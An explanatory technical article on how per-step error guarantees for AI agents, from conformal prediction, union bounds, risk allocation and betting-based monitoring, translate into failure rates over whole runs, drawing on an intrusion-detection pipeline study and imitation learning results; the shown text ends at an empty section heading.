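# Error rates per decision and failure rates over whole runs of AI agents

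## What a guarantee per decision says about a whole run

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out a task by choosing and taking a sequence of actions. Most current agents run on a large language model. The model proposes an action, such as a web search or a file edit, the surrounding software executes it, and the model reads the result before proposing the next one. A step is one such decision. A run is everything the agent does from the start of a task to its end, which papers also call an episode or trajectory. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on agents that do long tasks and found a persistent gap between what models can do in one step and what whole systems can reliably finish.

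At each step, an agent can act or ask a person or a more reliable system for help. A simple way to choose is to set a deference threshold, a level of uncertainty above which the agent asks. Lowering the threshold reduces mistakes but makes the agent interrupt people more often. Statistical methods can be used to set the threshold so that the probability of a wrong decision at a single step stays below a chosen figure, which is a per-step guarantee. But whoever assigned the task mostly cares about the run failure rate, the probability that a whole run contains a failure of the kind that matters.

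### Setting a threshold from past cases

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s, turns a model's rough estimate of its uncertainty into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It needs a calibration set of past examples with known outcomes that were not used to train the model. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes the procedure. Each of the n calibration examples gets a score that is high where the model did badly, such as one minus the probability the model assigned to the right answer. With the scores sorted in ascending order, q is the score in position (n+1)(1−α), rounded up, where α is the chosen error level. For a new case, the answer set contains every answer with a score of at most q.

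Suppose the calibration set holds 19 past decisions and α is 10%. Then (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so q is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.70, the answer set contains every action the model gives a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives three options probabilities of 85%, 10% and 5%, the set contains only the first, and the agent takes it. If the probabilities are 50%, 40% and 10%, the set contains the first two, so the agent asks.

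The new case's score is equally likely to land in any of the 20 places in the order, and in 18 of them it is no higher than q (ties can only raise this count). So the set contains the right action with a probability of at least 90%, however bad the model is. A bad model produces large sets, which make the agent ask constantly. More data narrows the range in which the probability can lie. With the 500 or so examples that Angelopoulos and Bates have in mind, it is between 90% and 90.2%.

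If the agent acts only when its set holds a single action, it can go wrong only when the set misses the right action, which happens in at most 10% of all steps. Its selective risk, the error rate among the steps where it acts on its own, can be higher. An agent that asks for help at half of its steps may get up to 20% of its own actions wrong without breaking the guarantee.

The counting argument requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable, but the argument does not require independence. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives an example of two binary values that are (0,1) or (1,0) with probability 3/8 each, and (0,0) or (1,1) with probability 1/8 each. Swapping the two values leaves their joint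 distribution unchanged, but they are dependent because the second is three times as likely to differ from the first as to match it.

The resulting 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets and new cases. An agent that gets every easy case right and every hard case wrong meets that figure as long as hard cases make up no more than a tenth of the total.

Coverage treats all errors alike, even though some are worse than others. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to the expected value of any bounded loss that never rises as the threshold becomes more cautious. For each candidate threshold, the method adds the losses on the n calibration cases to the largest possible loss B, which stands for the case still to come, and divides the total by n+1. It then chooses the least cautious threshold for which the result is at most α. To set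 a deference threshold, the loss can be defined as 1 when the agent acts and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. If the agent would have acted wrongly in k calibration cases, the condition is (k+1)/(n+1) ≤ α. With 999 calibration cases and a target of 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine errors among them.

The 2022 paper shows that without the condition that more caution never increases the loss, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B whatever the target. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two parts, first that a monotone loss makes the chosen threshold stable and then that stability controls the risk. The second part can also apply to losses that make the threshold stable for other reasons. When the condition holds, the method tends to be somewhat too careful. Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk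 control via a generalization of e-closure*, measured an average risk of 14.21% at a target of 15% on an image classification task with 50 calibration examples. Their refinement brought the risk to 14.95% and cut the average answer set from 10.77 labels to 8.92.

### One error in a thousand, a thousand times

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of error at each step of a 1,000-step task, and assume for now that any error ruins the run. The average number of errors per run is exactly one, because averages add up regardless of how the errors depend on each other. The number of runs that fail, however, depends on whether the errors are concentrated in a few runs or spread over many.

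When a single error makes a run fail, a guarantee that each step has a 0.1% chance of error is compatible with very different failure rates over runs of 1,000 steps. If errors are independent, the chance of a run without errors is 0.999^1,000, or 36.8%, so 63.2% of runs fail. If the agent misreads its instructions in one run out of a thousand and then gets every step wrong, but otherwise makes no errors, only 0.1% of runs fail. If the agent's only error in each run is falling into a trap that is equally likely to be at any step, every run fails.

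The agent with the trap is the worst case. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, however the events depend on each other. Here that sum is 1,000 × 0.1% = 100%.

| Error probability per step | Run failure rate over 1,000 steps, errors coincide perfectly | Errors independent | Union bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 99.996% | 100% |
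| 0.1% | 0.1% | 63.2% | 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 1.0% | 1% |

To keep a run of 1,000 independent steps below a 1% failure rate, each step needs an error probability of about 0.00001, or one in 100,000. The union bound, which holds for any dependence between errors, gives almost the same figure, so at low targets, guarding against the worst possible dependence requires a barely stricter limit than assuming independence. But if the errors coincide perfectly, 1% per step would be enough. The limit is then a thousand times stricter than necessary, and the agent presumably asks for help far more often to meet it.

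There is also an exact formula, which Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, use to explain why reliability at the level of steps does not carry over to runs. Its ingredient is the hazard, the probability of failing at a step given that no failure has happened before it. Writing λ₁, λ₂ and so on for the hazards at successive steps of a run of T steps,

probability that the run succeeds = (1 − λ₁) × (1 − λ₂) × … × (1 − λ_T).

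This is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact however the errors depend on each other, as long as the hazards exist. The three agents above differ only in their hazards. When errors are independent, the hazard is 0.1% at every step, and half of the runs have failed by step 693. For the agent that misreads its instructions, the hazard is 0.1% at the first step and zero afterwards, because an agent that gets the first step right has understood the task. For the agent with the trap, the hazard rises from 1/1,000 at the first step to 1/999 at the second, and keeps rising until it reaches 1/2 at the second-to-last step and 1 at the last.

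A per-step guarantee covers the average error at a step, taken over runs with and without earlier errors. Multiplying the steps' average success rates gives the success rate of the whole run only in special cases, such as when the steps are independent. Lin and colleagues show this with two steps that depend on the same flip of a fair coin. If both steps succeed on heads, each succeeds half the time, and so does the run. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, each still succeeds half the time, but the run never succeeds. A stated confidence of 50% is perfectly accurate for each step in both cases, and multiplying the two confidences gives 25% in both.

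The hazard at a given step is harder to estimate than an average, because only runs that have not failed before that step can be used to estimate it. With a constant hazard of 0.1% per step, about 368 of 1,000 recorded runs complete step 1,000 without failing.

### Failures that stay and errors that can be repaired

This arithmetic treats every error as an absorbing failure, one that cannot be undone, so a single error makes the whole run fail. Sending an email to the wrong recipient is an absorbing failure, but opening the wrong file usually is not, because the agent notices and opens another. Lin and colleagues restrict their product formula to absorbing failures because it does not fit agents that retry a failed tool call or revise a plan.

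Repairing errors can greatly lower the failure rate over whole runs. If the agent in the example corrects 99 of every 100 errors before they do damage, and the uncorrected ones are independent, it leaves an error uncorrected at one step in 100,000 and fails in about 1% of runs instead of 63.2%. A calibration set that marks a decision as wrong whenever it differs from an expert's choice doesn't separate harmless detours from errors that make a run fail.

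One could instead label a step as successful if the run can still end well after it. The product formula then holds by definition, even for agents that recover from mistakes. But nobody can determine the label during the run, because whether a good ending is still possible is roughly what one wanted to know in the first place.

### Watching a run by betting

Besides choosing a threshold in advance, an operator can protect a run by monitoring it and intervening when the evidence turns bad. Repetition causes problems here too, because a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time when used once will give one far more often when applied after every step. *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) points out that with many standard tests, a researcher who keeps collecting data and checking is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*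 (Sokolova and Sokolov, 2026) simulates a trial with 20 interim looks at the data, in which rules that did not account for the repetition raised the false alarm rate to 13–15%.

In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) measure the evidence against a claim by the wealth of someone who bets against it. For example, a sceptic who doubts that a coin is fair starts with one unit of money and, at every toss, stakes a fifth of her current wealth on heads at even odds. Heads multiplies her wealth by 1.2 and tails by 0.8. If the coin is fair, the average factor is exactly 1, and no rule for when to stop can raise her expected wealth above one unit. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, her wealth tends to grow by about 2% per toss.

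The sceptic's wealth is an e-process, which is a nonnegative running score whose expected value, if the hypothesis under test is true, is at most 1 no matter when one stops. If the hypothesis is true, the probability that the score ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For example, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. This result is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville proved in 1939 as a theorem about gamblers. The guarantee is anytime-valid, meaning that it covers all moments at once, however one decides when to look or stop.

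The same bet can test the claim that an agent's error probability is at most 0.1% at every step, whatever happened before. The wealth doubles at each error and is multiplied by 0.998/0.999 at each correct step. Five errors within the first 400 steps bring the wealth to about 21.5 and set off the alarm. If the claim is true, at most 5% of runs set off a false alarm, however long they last, so the 5% need not be divided among the steps. The monitor needs a person or program to recognise errors as they occur. Ville's inequality bounds the rate of false alarms but not the share of failing runs that pass without an alarm.

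A test that allows looks at the data at any time can be less sensitive than one designed for a fixed schedule. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulated trial, the e-process detected a real effect 72.3% of the time, against 86.1% for a rule designed around the 20 planned looks. When monitoring was continuous, the e-process had the advantage.

### Accumulation and dependence

Two obstacles make it hard to get from a per-step guarantee to a low failure rate over a whole run. The first is that risk accumulates across steps, so a longer run leaves less permitted risk for each step, however it is divided, and small error levels require a lot of data. Conformal methods can give a useful threshold at level α only if the calibration set has at least 1/α − 1 examples. An error level of 0.00001 therefore requires at least 99,999 past decisions with known outcomes, and with only that many, the threshold must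 be strict enough to exclude every error among them.

The second obstacle is that earlier choices shape later situations. An agent that deletes the wrong file at step 40 faces a problem at step 41 that may be unlike anything in its calibration set, and experiments on agent traces find that errors at different steps are linked. Steps within a run are generally not exchangeable. Collecting decisions from a human expert, or from the same agent with a different threshold, does not help much, because those records describe situations that resulted from other choices. Changing the threshold changes how often the agent receives help, which in turn changes the situations the threshold was meant to handle.

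Whole runs may well be exchangeable even when their steps are not, for example when tasks arrive independently from a stable source and the agent starts each one afresh. Conformal prediction and conformal risk control work for any unit, so one can calibrate on runs. A target of 1% then requires at least 99 completed runs with known outcomes. At 1,000 steps each, these runs contain almost as many steps as before, but there are only 99 outcomes to judge. The difficulty is now in calibrating the threshold, which requires knowing how each run would have ended if the agent had asked more or less often.

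## Dividing one risk budget among the steps: an intrusion-detection pipeline

The most direct way to limit a whole run's failure rate is to treat the limit as a budget and give each step a share. Without this division, failures add up quickly. In *PASC*, Kotte (2026) simulated a language-processing pipeline in which each stage's answer set had its own 90% guarantee of containing the right answer. With six stages, all the answer sets contained the right answer in only about 53% of cases, which is what six independent steps would give (0.9⁶).

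Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, studied how to divide a risk budget in a two-step pipeline for detecting network attacks. A language model first sorts a traffic flow, a record of data passing between computers, into one of five categories, such as normal traffic, denial of service or probing. It then picks the variant of the attack from four candidates. Each step uses its own conformal threshold to produce a set of answers, and the run fails if either set misses the right label. Li intends this approach for classifiers that come from different suppliers, so nobody can calibrate them together. When joint calibration is possible, Li recommends Kotte's method, which sets one threshold from the worst step of each past run and needs no division.

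### Equal shares and the product bound

Let α be the permitted run failure rate and K the number of steps. If step k has an error probability of at most α_k, the union bound gives

probability that the run fails ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_K.

Any shares that add up to α therefore work, and the simplest choice is an equal share of α/K for each step. With a budget of 10% and two steps, the threshold at each step has to keep that step's error rate below 5%.

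A slightly tighter bound follows from the chain rule. If the hazard at step k, meaning the failure rate among runs with no earlier failure, is at most α_k, the run succeeds with a probability of at least (1 − α₁) × … × (1 − α_K). With two steps at 5%, at most 9.75% of runs then fail, instead of 10%. An ordinary conformal threshold doesn't guarantee this, because it only limits the error rate over all runs. Suppose each of two steps fails in 5% of runs, but they never fail in the same run. The second step's hazard is then 5/95, or about 5.3%, and 10% of all runs fail. Li proves the product bound but does not check whether the two classifiers meet its condition. The gain from the product bound is also small. For a budget of 10% over 1,000 steps, it would raise each step's share from 0.01% to about 0.0105%.

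Li tested six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on two public datasets, CIC-IDS-2018 and RT-IoT2022, using five random splits for each pair of model and dataset. Li set the thresholds with 500 calibration examples from CIC-IDS-2018 and 150 from RT-IoT2022. At a target of 90%, both answer sets contained the right label in 92.7% of runs on average. One of the twelve pairs reached only 89.4%, which is compatible with the guarantee because the guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets. All the test flows were attacks, denial of service in one dataset and probes in the other, so the experiment did not measure how the whole pipeline handles normal traffic.

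### When errors fall on the same runs

For two steps, one more number turns the union bound into an exact formula. If p₁ and p₂ are the error rates and ρ is the correlation between the two errors, which lies between −1 and 1, then

probability that the run fails = p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂ − ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The terms after p₁ + p₂ remove the runs in which both steps fail, because the plain sum counts them twice. The same formula for success, with success rates s₁ and s₂, is

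probability that both steps succeed = s₁s₂ + ρ√(s₁(1 − s₁)s₂(1 − s₂)).

In Lin and colleagues' coin example, each step has a success rate of 1/2, so both succeed with probability 1/4 + ρ/4. This probability is 1/2 when both steps succeed on heads (ρ = 1) and 0 when they succeed on opposite sides of the coin (ρ = −1). The product of the two confidences, 1/4, is correct only when ρ is 0. Calibrating each step gives s₁ and s₂ but doesn't determine ρ.

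In Li's experiment the correlation depended heavily on the dataset. On CIC-IDS-2018 it lay between −0.04 and 0.05, and the average run failure rate was just under 10%, so the union bound was very close to the actual rate. On RT-IoT2022 the correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.78, and only 4.8% of runs failed, well below the 10% bound. Most of that gap arose because the two classifiers each missed the right label only about 3.4% of the time, rather than the 5% they were allowed, which lowers the sum to 6.8%. Overlapping errors account for the remaining two percentage points.

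The errors on RT-IoT2022 seem to coincide because some flows are hard for any model. When Li used different models for the two steps, the average correlation stayed at 0.51. When Li shuffled the flows so that the two steps no longer processed the same flow, the correlation fell to 0.006. An earlier version of the experiment gave an average correlation of 0.78 across both datasets, but its second label only renamed the first, which made the errors coincide. Anyone who measures dependence between an agent's steps can make the same mistake by giving two steps labels that carry the same information.

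Positive correlation between failures lowers the failure rate of a chain, which fails if any step fails, but raises that of a backup system, which fails only if all its parts fail. Li illustrates this with two steps that each fail 5% of the time and whose failures have a correlation of 0.298, the average in the experiment. At least one step fails in 8.3% of runs, compared with 9.75% under independence. Both fail in 1.67% of runs, compared with 0.25%. If the second step were meant to catch the first step's errors, it would miss almost seven times as many as it would under independence.

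### Why three steps are harder than two

If we extend the two-step formula to three or more steps by adding up all the error rates and subtracting the overlap of every pair of steps, we get a lower bound on the failure rate, which can be far below the true rate. Suppose three steps always fail together, in 5% of runs. The error rates add up to 15%, and each of the three pairs has an overlap of 5%, so the formula gives 15% − 15% = 0, although 5% of runs fail. It counts each failed run three times and then subtracts it three times. An exact formula would add back the runs in which all three steps fail, and with more steps it would also need terms for every larger group.

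The bound can be repaired by subtracting fewer overlaps. If the K steps are drawn as points, a spanning tree is a set of K − 1 lines that connects all the points without forming a loop. The run failure rate is at most the sum of the error rates minus the overlaps of the pairs joined by the tree's lines. This holds because the sum counts a run in which m steps fail m times, and the tree has at most m − 1 lines among those m points. The subtraction therefore removes the run at most m − 1 times, so it is still counted at least once. In the example, a tree joins two of the three pairs, and the bound is 15% − 10% = 5%, which is the exact run failure rate.

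The bound, which D. Hunter published in 1976, holds for every tree, so one can choose the tree with the largest overlaps. It is still only an upper bound, because pairs do not contain all the relevant information. Li constructs two cases in which three steps each fail half the time and each pair fails together 27% of the time:

| Number of steps that fail in a run | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
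| None | 27% | 4% |
| One | 0% | 69% |
| Two | 69% | 0% |
| Three | 4% | 27% |
| Run failure rate | 73% | 96% |

Data about single steps and pairs cannot distinguish these two cases, however much is collected. The tree bound is 150% − 54% = 96% for both, and for three steps no valid bound based on the same information can be lower. Li's experiments cover only two steps, so they don't test the tree bound on a longer pipeline.

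### Proving that a pipeline beats its budget

The union bound comes from the thresholds alone. To show that a particular pipeline fails less often than its budget allows, an operator needs an audit, a sample of new runs with known right answers. If the audit records both steps of each run, the operator can count the runs in which either step failed and calculate an upper confidence limit for the failure rate. With 3,500 audit runs on one dataset and 1,376 on the other, Li obtained an average limit of 8.6% at 95% confidence, which is 13.7% below the budget of 10%. With 397 and 109 runs, the average limit had been 12.4%, higher than the figure the union bound gives without an audit.

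Li also calculated a modular certificate, which adds upper limits for the two separate error rates and subtracts a lower limit for their overlap. It came to 9.9%, an improvement of just 0.6%, because the statistical uncertainty of three estimates adds up. It is the version that extends to longer pipelines through the tree bound.

These gains compare two kinds of guarantee: the 10% is an average over all the calibration sets that could have been drawn, while an audit limit applies to the thresholds actually in use. An operator responsible for one deployed system may want the audit even when its limit is no lower than 10%. In the joint audit, seven of the twelve combinations had an average limit below 10%. The other five were all on CIC-IDS-2018, where the true failure rate was already close to 10%.

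Rare overlaps also take a lot of data to detect. The modular certificate can subtract something for overlap only if both steps fail in at least one audited run. A 95% chance of observing such a run requires auditing about 3/p runs, where p is the probability that both steps fail. If p is 0.1%, that is about 3,000 runs.

### The same budget over a thousand steps

A 10% risk budget split equally over 1,000 steps allows 0.01% per step. A conformal threshold at that level requires at least 9,999 calibration examples. With exactly that many, the threshold is the highest score among them, so one mislabelled example can determine it. With fewer, the answer set must include every possible action, so the agent always asks. The calibration sets in Li's experiment were large enough to support a 10% budget over at most 50 steps on one dataset and 15 on the other.

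*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs into this limit with controllers that must respect safety constraints. With two constraints, 1,000 steps and a target run failure rate of 2%, the union bound allows an error of 0.001% per constraint and step, which requires about 100,000 calibration examples. With 2,000 examples, the smallest usable level is about 0.05%, which raises the bound to 100%. The paper therefore presents its measured error rates as a diagnostic and claims no certificate for whole runs.

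If every step has its own classifier, each classifier must meet the requirement. A calibration set of 9,999 runs with 1,000 decisions each contains almost ten million decisions to label. An agent that uses the same decision rule at every step could pool the decisions from all its steps, but then a decision late in a run must be exchangeable with the pooled ones.

The tree bound does not help much either for a pipeline this long. Two steps that each fail in 0.01% of runs can fail together in at most 0.01% of runs. Even if they always fail together, an operator would have to audit about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one joint failure, and the tree has 999 pairs of steps.

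If the number of steps isn't known in advance, step t can get a shrinking share of the risk budget α, such as 6α/(π²t²). The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … sums to π²/6, so the total never exceeds α, however long the run lasts. With α = 10%, the first step gets about 6.1%, the tenth gets 0.06%, and the first ten together use 94% of the budget. Step 1,000 gets about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and a conformal threshold at that level would need more than 16 million calibration examples.

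Shares that decrease more slowly leave more of the budget for late steps. Shares proportional to 1/((t + 1) ln²(t + 1)) leave about 10⁻⁶ for step 1,000. But no series of decreasing shares can leave more than α/1,000 for that step, since the 999 shares before it are at least as large. An agent that does not know the length of its task can therefore at best match the equal share that an agent that does know it could give its last step.

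Inverse-square shares are common in learning theory, where their small size matters much less than it does for conformal thresholds. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2019), for example, allows a failure probability of δ/(2n²) after n steps and sums these over all n. The error margin in that proof depends on the share only through the square root of a logarithm, so a far smaller share widens it only a little. By contrast, the amount of data a conformal threshold requires is inversely proportional to the share.

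### Spending risk where it buys the most

Dividing a risk budget equally is simple but rarely best. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, explain unequal division with the example of a racing driver who wants to finish quickly with at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall. Driving close to the wall saves time at a corner but not on a straight. A good driver therefore keeps a wide margin on the straights and takes most of the permitted risk at the corner.

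Their method, iterative risk allocation, starts with equal shares and finds the best path that respects them. At some steps the path comes as close to the obstacle as the share permits, while at others it stays further away and uses less than its share of the risk. The algorithm takes part of the unused risk, divides it equally among the steps that have used up their shares, and plans again. Ayton and Levine (2016) point out in *Iterative Risk Allocation* that removing unused risk does not affect the current solution, and that the extra risk elsewhere can only help. Each round's path is therefore at least as good as the last, although the procedure may stop short of the best possible allocation.

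Ono and Williams simulated an underwater vehicle that had to stay close to the seafloor for 20 steps with at most a 5% chance of hitting it. With their method, the vehicle crashed in 3.7% of 100,000 simulated runs. With an older, more conservative method, it crashed in fewer than 0.001% of runs, but its planned path was on average almost twice as high above the seafloor. A third method, based on random samples, planned a slightly lower path, but the vehicle crashed in 8.5% of runs, above the 5% limit.

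The union bound wastes little of the risk budget in such problems. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, note that it is exact when failures are mutually exclusive, as collisions with two separate obstacles are. If N constraints always fail together, it wastes (N − 1)/N of the budget, but they expect most practical problems to be closer to the first case. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) still uses the bound to divide risk.

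Motion planners can use small shares of the risk budget because they assume a known distribution of disturbances. With normally distributed noise, a 10% risk of crossing a boundary requires a margin of 1.28 standard deviations, and a 0.01% risk requires 3.72. Making the share a thousand times smaller therefore makes the margin about three times wider. A conformal threshold assumes no such distribution, and the same reduction raises the minimum calibration set from 9 examples to 9,999.

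For an AI agent, the most effective way to reduce the calibration data needed is probably to give many steps no share of the risk budget. A step needs no share if it cannot cause a lasting failure, or if the agent always asks a reliable helper at that step. If only 20 of 1,000 steps can do lasting damage, a 10% budget leaves 0.5% for each, which requires at least 199 calibration examples. Someone has to identify those 20 steps beforehand, and the guarantee does not cover mistakes in that choice.

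Li compared equal shares with splits of 70:30 and 30:70 between the two classifiers. With a total budget of 5%, equal shares gave the highest coverage, 96.7% compared with 96.1% and 95.9%. At 10%, equal shares tied with the split that gave more to the first step. But the union bound gives all three splits the same guarantee, and coverage above the target is unused budget. It would be more useful to compare how often the agent asks for help under each split.

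The shares should also be fixed before the run. If an agent chooses its next share after seeing how the run is going, a guarantee that averages over all runs no longer applies to that choice. One way to let risk depend on the situation is to limit the expected number of failures, which is never smaller than the probability of at least one failure. Ono built this limit into dynamic programming, a method that finds the best action for each state, by adding a penalty for expected failures. Ono's examples included landings on Mars and the Moon.

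### Smaller shares and requests for help

Giving a step a smaller share of the risk budget raises the conformal threshold, so answer sets grow and the agent more often has several actions it cannot rule out. If the right action had a probability of 0.2% in the worst of 9,999 calibration cases, then at a threshold for 0.01% errors the answer set includes every action with a probability of at least 0.2%. The agent can then act without asking for help only when all the alternatives fall below 0.2%. If it asks at 1% of steps, it makes ten requests on average in a run of 1,000 steps.

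Forecasting has the same problem. *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) calculates that 95% confidence over a whole forecast requires 99% confidence at each step if there are five time steps, and 99.75% if there are 20. It describes the resulting intervals as often uninformative. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) divides a failure probability equally among the steps of a robot's path, so the regions the robot must avoid grow as the path gets longer.

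For a very accurate classifier, reducing the risk budget can at first reduce requests for help rather than increase them. In Li's experiment, fewer than 0.1% of answer sets held more than one label, but about 3.6% were empty at the first step and 4.3% at the second because no label was probable enough to pass the threshold. A somewhat smaller budget would put a single label in many of the empty sets, and those cases would no longer need help. Only a further reduction would add second and third labels.

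Li stresses that the rate of missed labels differs from the rate of requests for help. Li does not calculate the request rate, but it can be roughly estimated from the averages. If the pipeline asked for help whenever a set was empty, it would ask in at most 8% of runs. The sets missed the right label 4.1% of the time at the first step and 4.4% at the second, so nearly all the misses were empty sets. The pipeline would act on a wrong label in only about 0.5% of runs. For an agent that can ask for help, the 7.3% failure rate based on missed labels may therefore greatly overstate the harm, though the theory guarantees only the 10% limit.

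### A valid sum of invalid guarantees

The union bound holds whatever the dependence between steps, but it relies on the error rates of the individual steps, which can be wrong. Li tested this by moving the first classifier and its threshold from one dataset to the other. In all twelve combinations of model and direction, the answer set left out the right category for every one of the 2,000 test flows. The error rate was 100% instead of the intended 5% or 10%, and no division of the risk budget could have made up for that.

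Two of the models still ranked the right category first for 77% and 78% of the unfamiliar flows, but they were less confident. On its own dataset, one model was usually so certain that its threshold admitted only labels with a probability of at least 98.8%. On the other dataset, it never gave the right label more than 86.6%. In every combination, at least 96% of the answer sets were empty, so an agent that asks when its set is empty would have asked almost constantly. An operator could have noticed the problem without knowing any right answers. Empty sets would not reveal a shift that left a model confident but wrong.

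Within a single dataset, Li's pipeline avoids a subtler version of this problem because both classifiers read the same flow, and the first one's output does not alter it. The second classifier therefore receives the same kind of cases in use as in calibration, however often the first is wrong. This is not true of an agent whose actions shape its later situations.

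## How one mistake changes the steps that follow: imitation learning and agent traces

An agent that edits files or drives a car partly determines which situation it faces next. Researchers in imitation learning, where a program learns to act from an expert's recorded decisions, worked out how this affects whole runs years before language models became agents. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats each recorded situation and the expert's action in it as an ordinary training example. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that this method assumes the learner will meet the same kinds of situations in use as in training, and that the learner's own actions break this assumption.

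### How the damage grows with the square of the length

Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of an expert who never left the road. In the situations the expert met, the program chooses a wrong action with probability ε. The recordings contain no examples of getting back onto the road, so in the worst case the program gets every step after its first mistake wrong.

Until its first mistake, the program does what the expert would have done, so it is still in a situation the expert could have reached. The probability that the first mistake happens at step t is therefore at most ε. In a run of T steps, that mistake spoils step t and the T − t steps after it, which makes T − t + 1 steps. Adding up over all possible positions of the first mistake gives

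average number of wrong steps ≤ ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

Ross and Bagnell's bound is εT², about twice as large, because their ε is an average over the steps of a run, and mistakes may cluster at the start. With 100 steps and an ε of 0.1%, the program could get the first step wrong in 10% of runs and make no new mistakes later. All 100 steps are wrong in each of those runs, so the average is 10 wrong steps per run, which equals εT².

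The next table shows the average number of wrong steps per run when ε is 0.1% at every step.

| Steps in a run | Program recovers at once | Program never recovers | Bound εT² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

The extra factor of T applies to how much goes wrong within a run, not to the share of runs that fail. By the union bound, the probability that a run contains any mistake is at most εT, whether or not the program recovers. Mistakes change the situations the program faces, but only after the first mistake, when the run already counts as failed, so the bound still holds. If failures are absorbing, then, an error rate measured on an expert's situations limits the run failure rate. The same is true for an agent that sometimes asks for help, as long as the helper does what the expert would have done.

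But any departure from the expert's choice then has to count as wrong, even a harmless one such as editing two files in a different order, because the recordings may not cover the situations that follow it.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own situations

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), Ross, Gordon and Bagnell removed much of the dependence on T with an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner drives, with the expert taking over at some steps in early rounds. The expert records what it would have done in every situation that comes up. The learner then trains on all the records so far and drives again. After some rounds, the records include situations that arise only from the learner's mistakes, such as a car drifting towards the edge of the road.

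Now suppose the trained learner makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations it reaches itself. Because ε is measured in the same situations the learner meets in use, the average number of mistakes per run is εT. Let u be the largest extra cost of a single mistake if the expert took over right after it. The average extra cost of a run is then at most uεT. For example, if the expert would need three extra steps to get the car back on the road, a run of 100 steps with an ε of 0.1% takes at most 0.3 extra steps on average.

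If a mistake sends the car over a cliff, even an expert cannot recover, so u can be as large as T and the bound is again εT². DAgger helps with mistakes that a good driver could correct but the learner has never seen anyone correct. If a failure is absorbing, meaning that no later action can undo it, the learner has to ask for help before it makes the mistake.

The method also takes a lot of the expert's time. Labelling every situation in 100 practice runs of 1,000 steps each requires 100,000 labels. In the original experiments, a human supplied the labels for a 3D racing game, and a near-optimal planning program supplied them for Super Mario Bros. The learner's ε may also be higher than in behaviour cloning, because it now covers awkward situations that the expert would have avoided.

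### When the extra dependence on length disappears

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that behaviour cloning can do as well as interactive methods on long tasks, depending on how much a single run can lose and how hard the expert's rule is to learn. For years before that, the comparison between εT² and uεT had looked like a reason to prefer interactive methods for such tasks.

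A simplified case shows why. Suppose the expert follows a fixed, deterministic rule, and the learner is given N candidate rules, including the expert's. It is trained on n expert runs and picks a candidate that agrees with the expert at every step of all of them. If a candidate would depart from the expert in more than a fraction δ of runs, the probability that it matches all n runs is at most (1 − δ)ⁿ ≤ e^(−δn). By the union bound, the probability that at least one such candidate matches all n runs is at most N × e^(−δn). With a million candidates and 1,000 expert runs, there is at least a 95% probability that the chosen rule departs from the expert in at most 1.7% of new runs.

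This calculation counts runs with a departure instead of adding up error rates over steps, so the length of the runs does not appear in it. The average loss is at most δ times the most that one run can lose. If the user cares only about whether the task succeeds, a run can lose at most one unit, and this limit stays the same for longer runs. If every wrong step adds one unit of loss, the limit grows linearly with T.

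The result depends on the learner using one rule for the whole run. If each step needs its own rule, with ten candidates per step, there are 10^T combinations. The required number of expert runs then grows in proportion to T, and if there is a penalty at every step, the quadratic growth returns. The expert's rule must also be among the candidates, or close to one of them. The general analysis by Foster and colleagues covers experts that act randomly and learners as complex as neural networks. These learners train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises them for giving a low probability to the expert's action.

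They also found that, without further assumptions about the learner's possible rules, interacting with the expert brings no improvement over learning from recorded runs. *Interactive And Hybrid Imitation Learning* disputes this result's use of labelled runs as the measure of labelling effort. When effort is measured by labelled situations instead, a version of DAgger that asks about one situation per round provably beats behaviour cloning if mistakes are easy to recover from. Counting situations seems more relevant for agents that ask for help at individual steps.

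### Calibration when the agent chooses the cases

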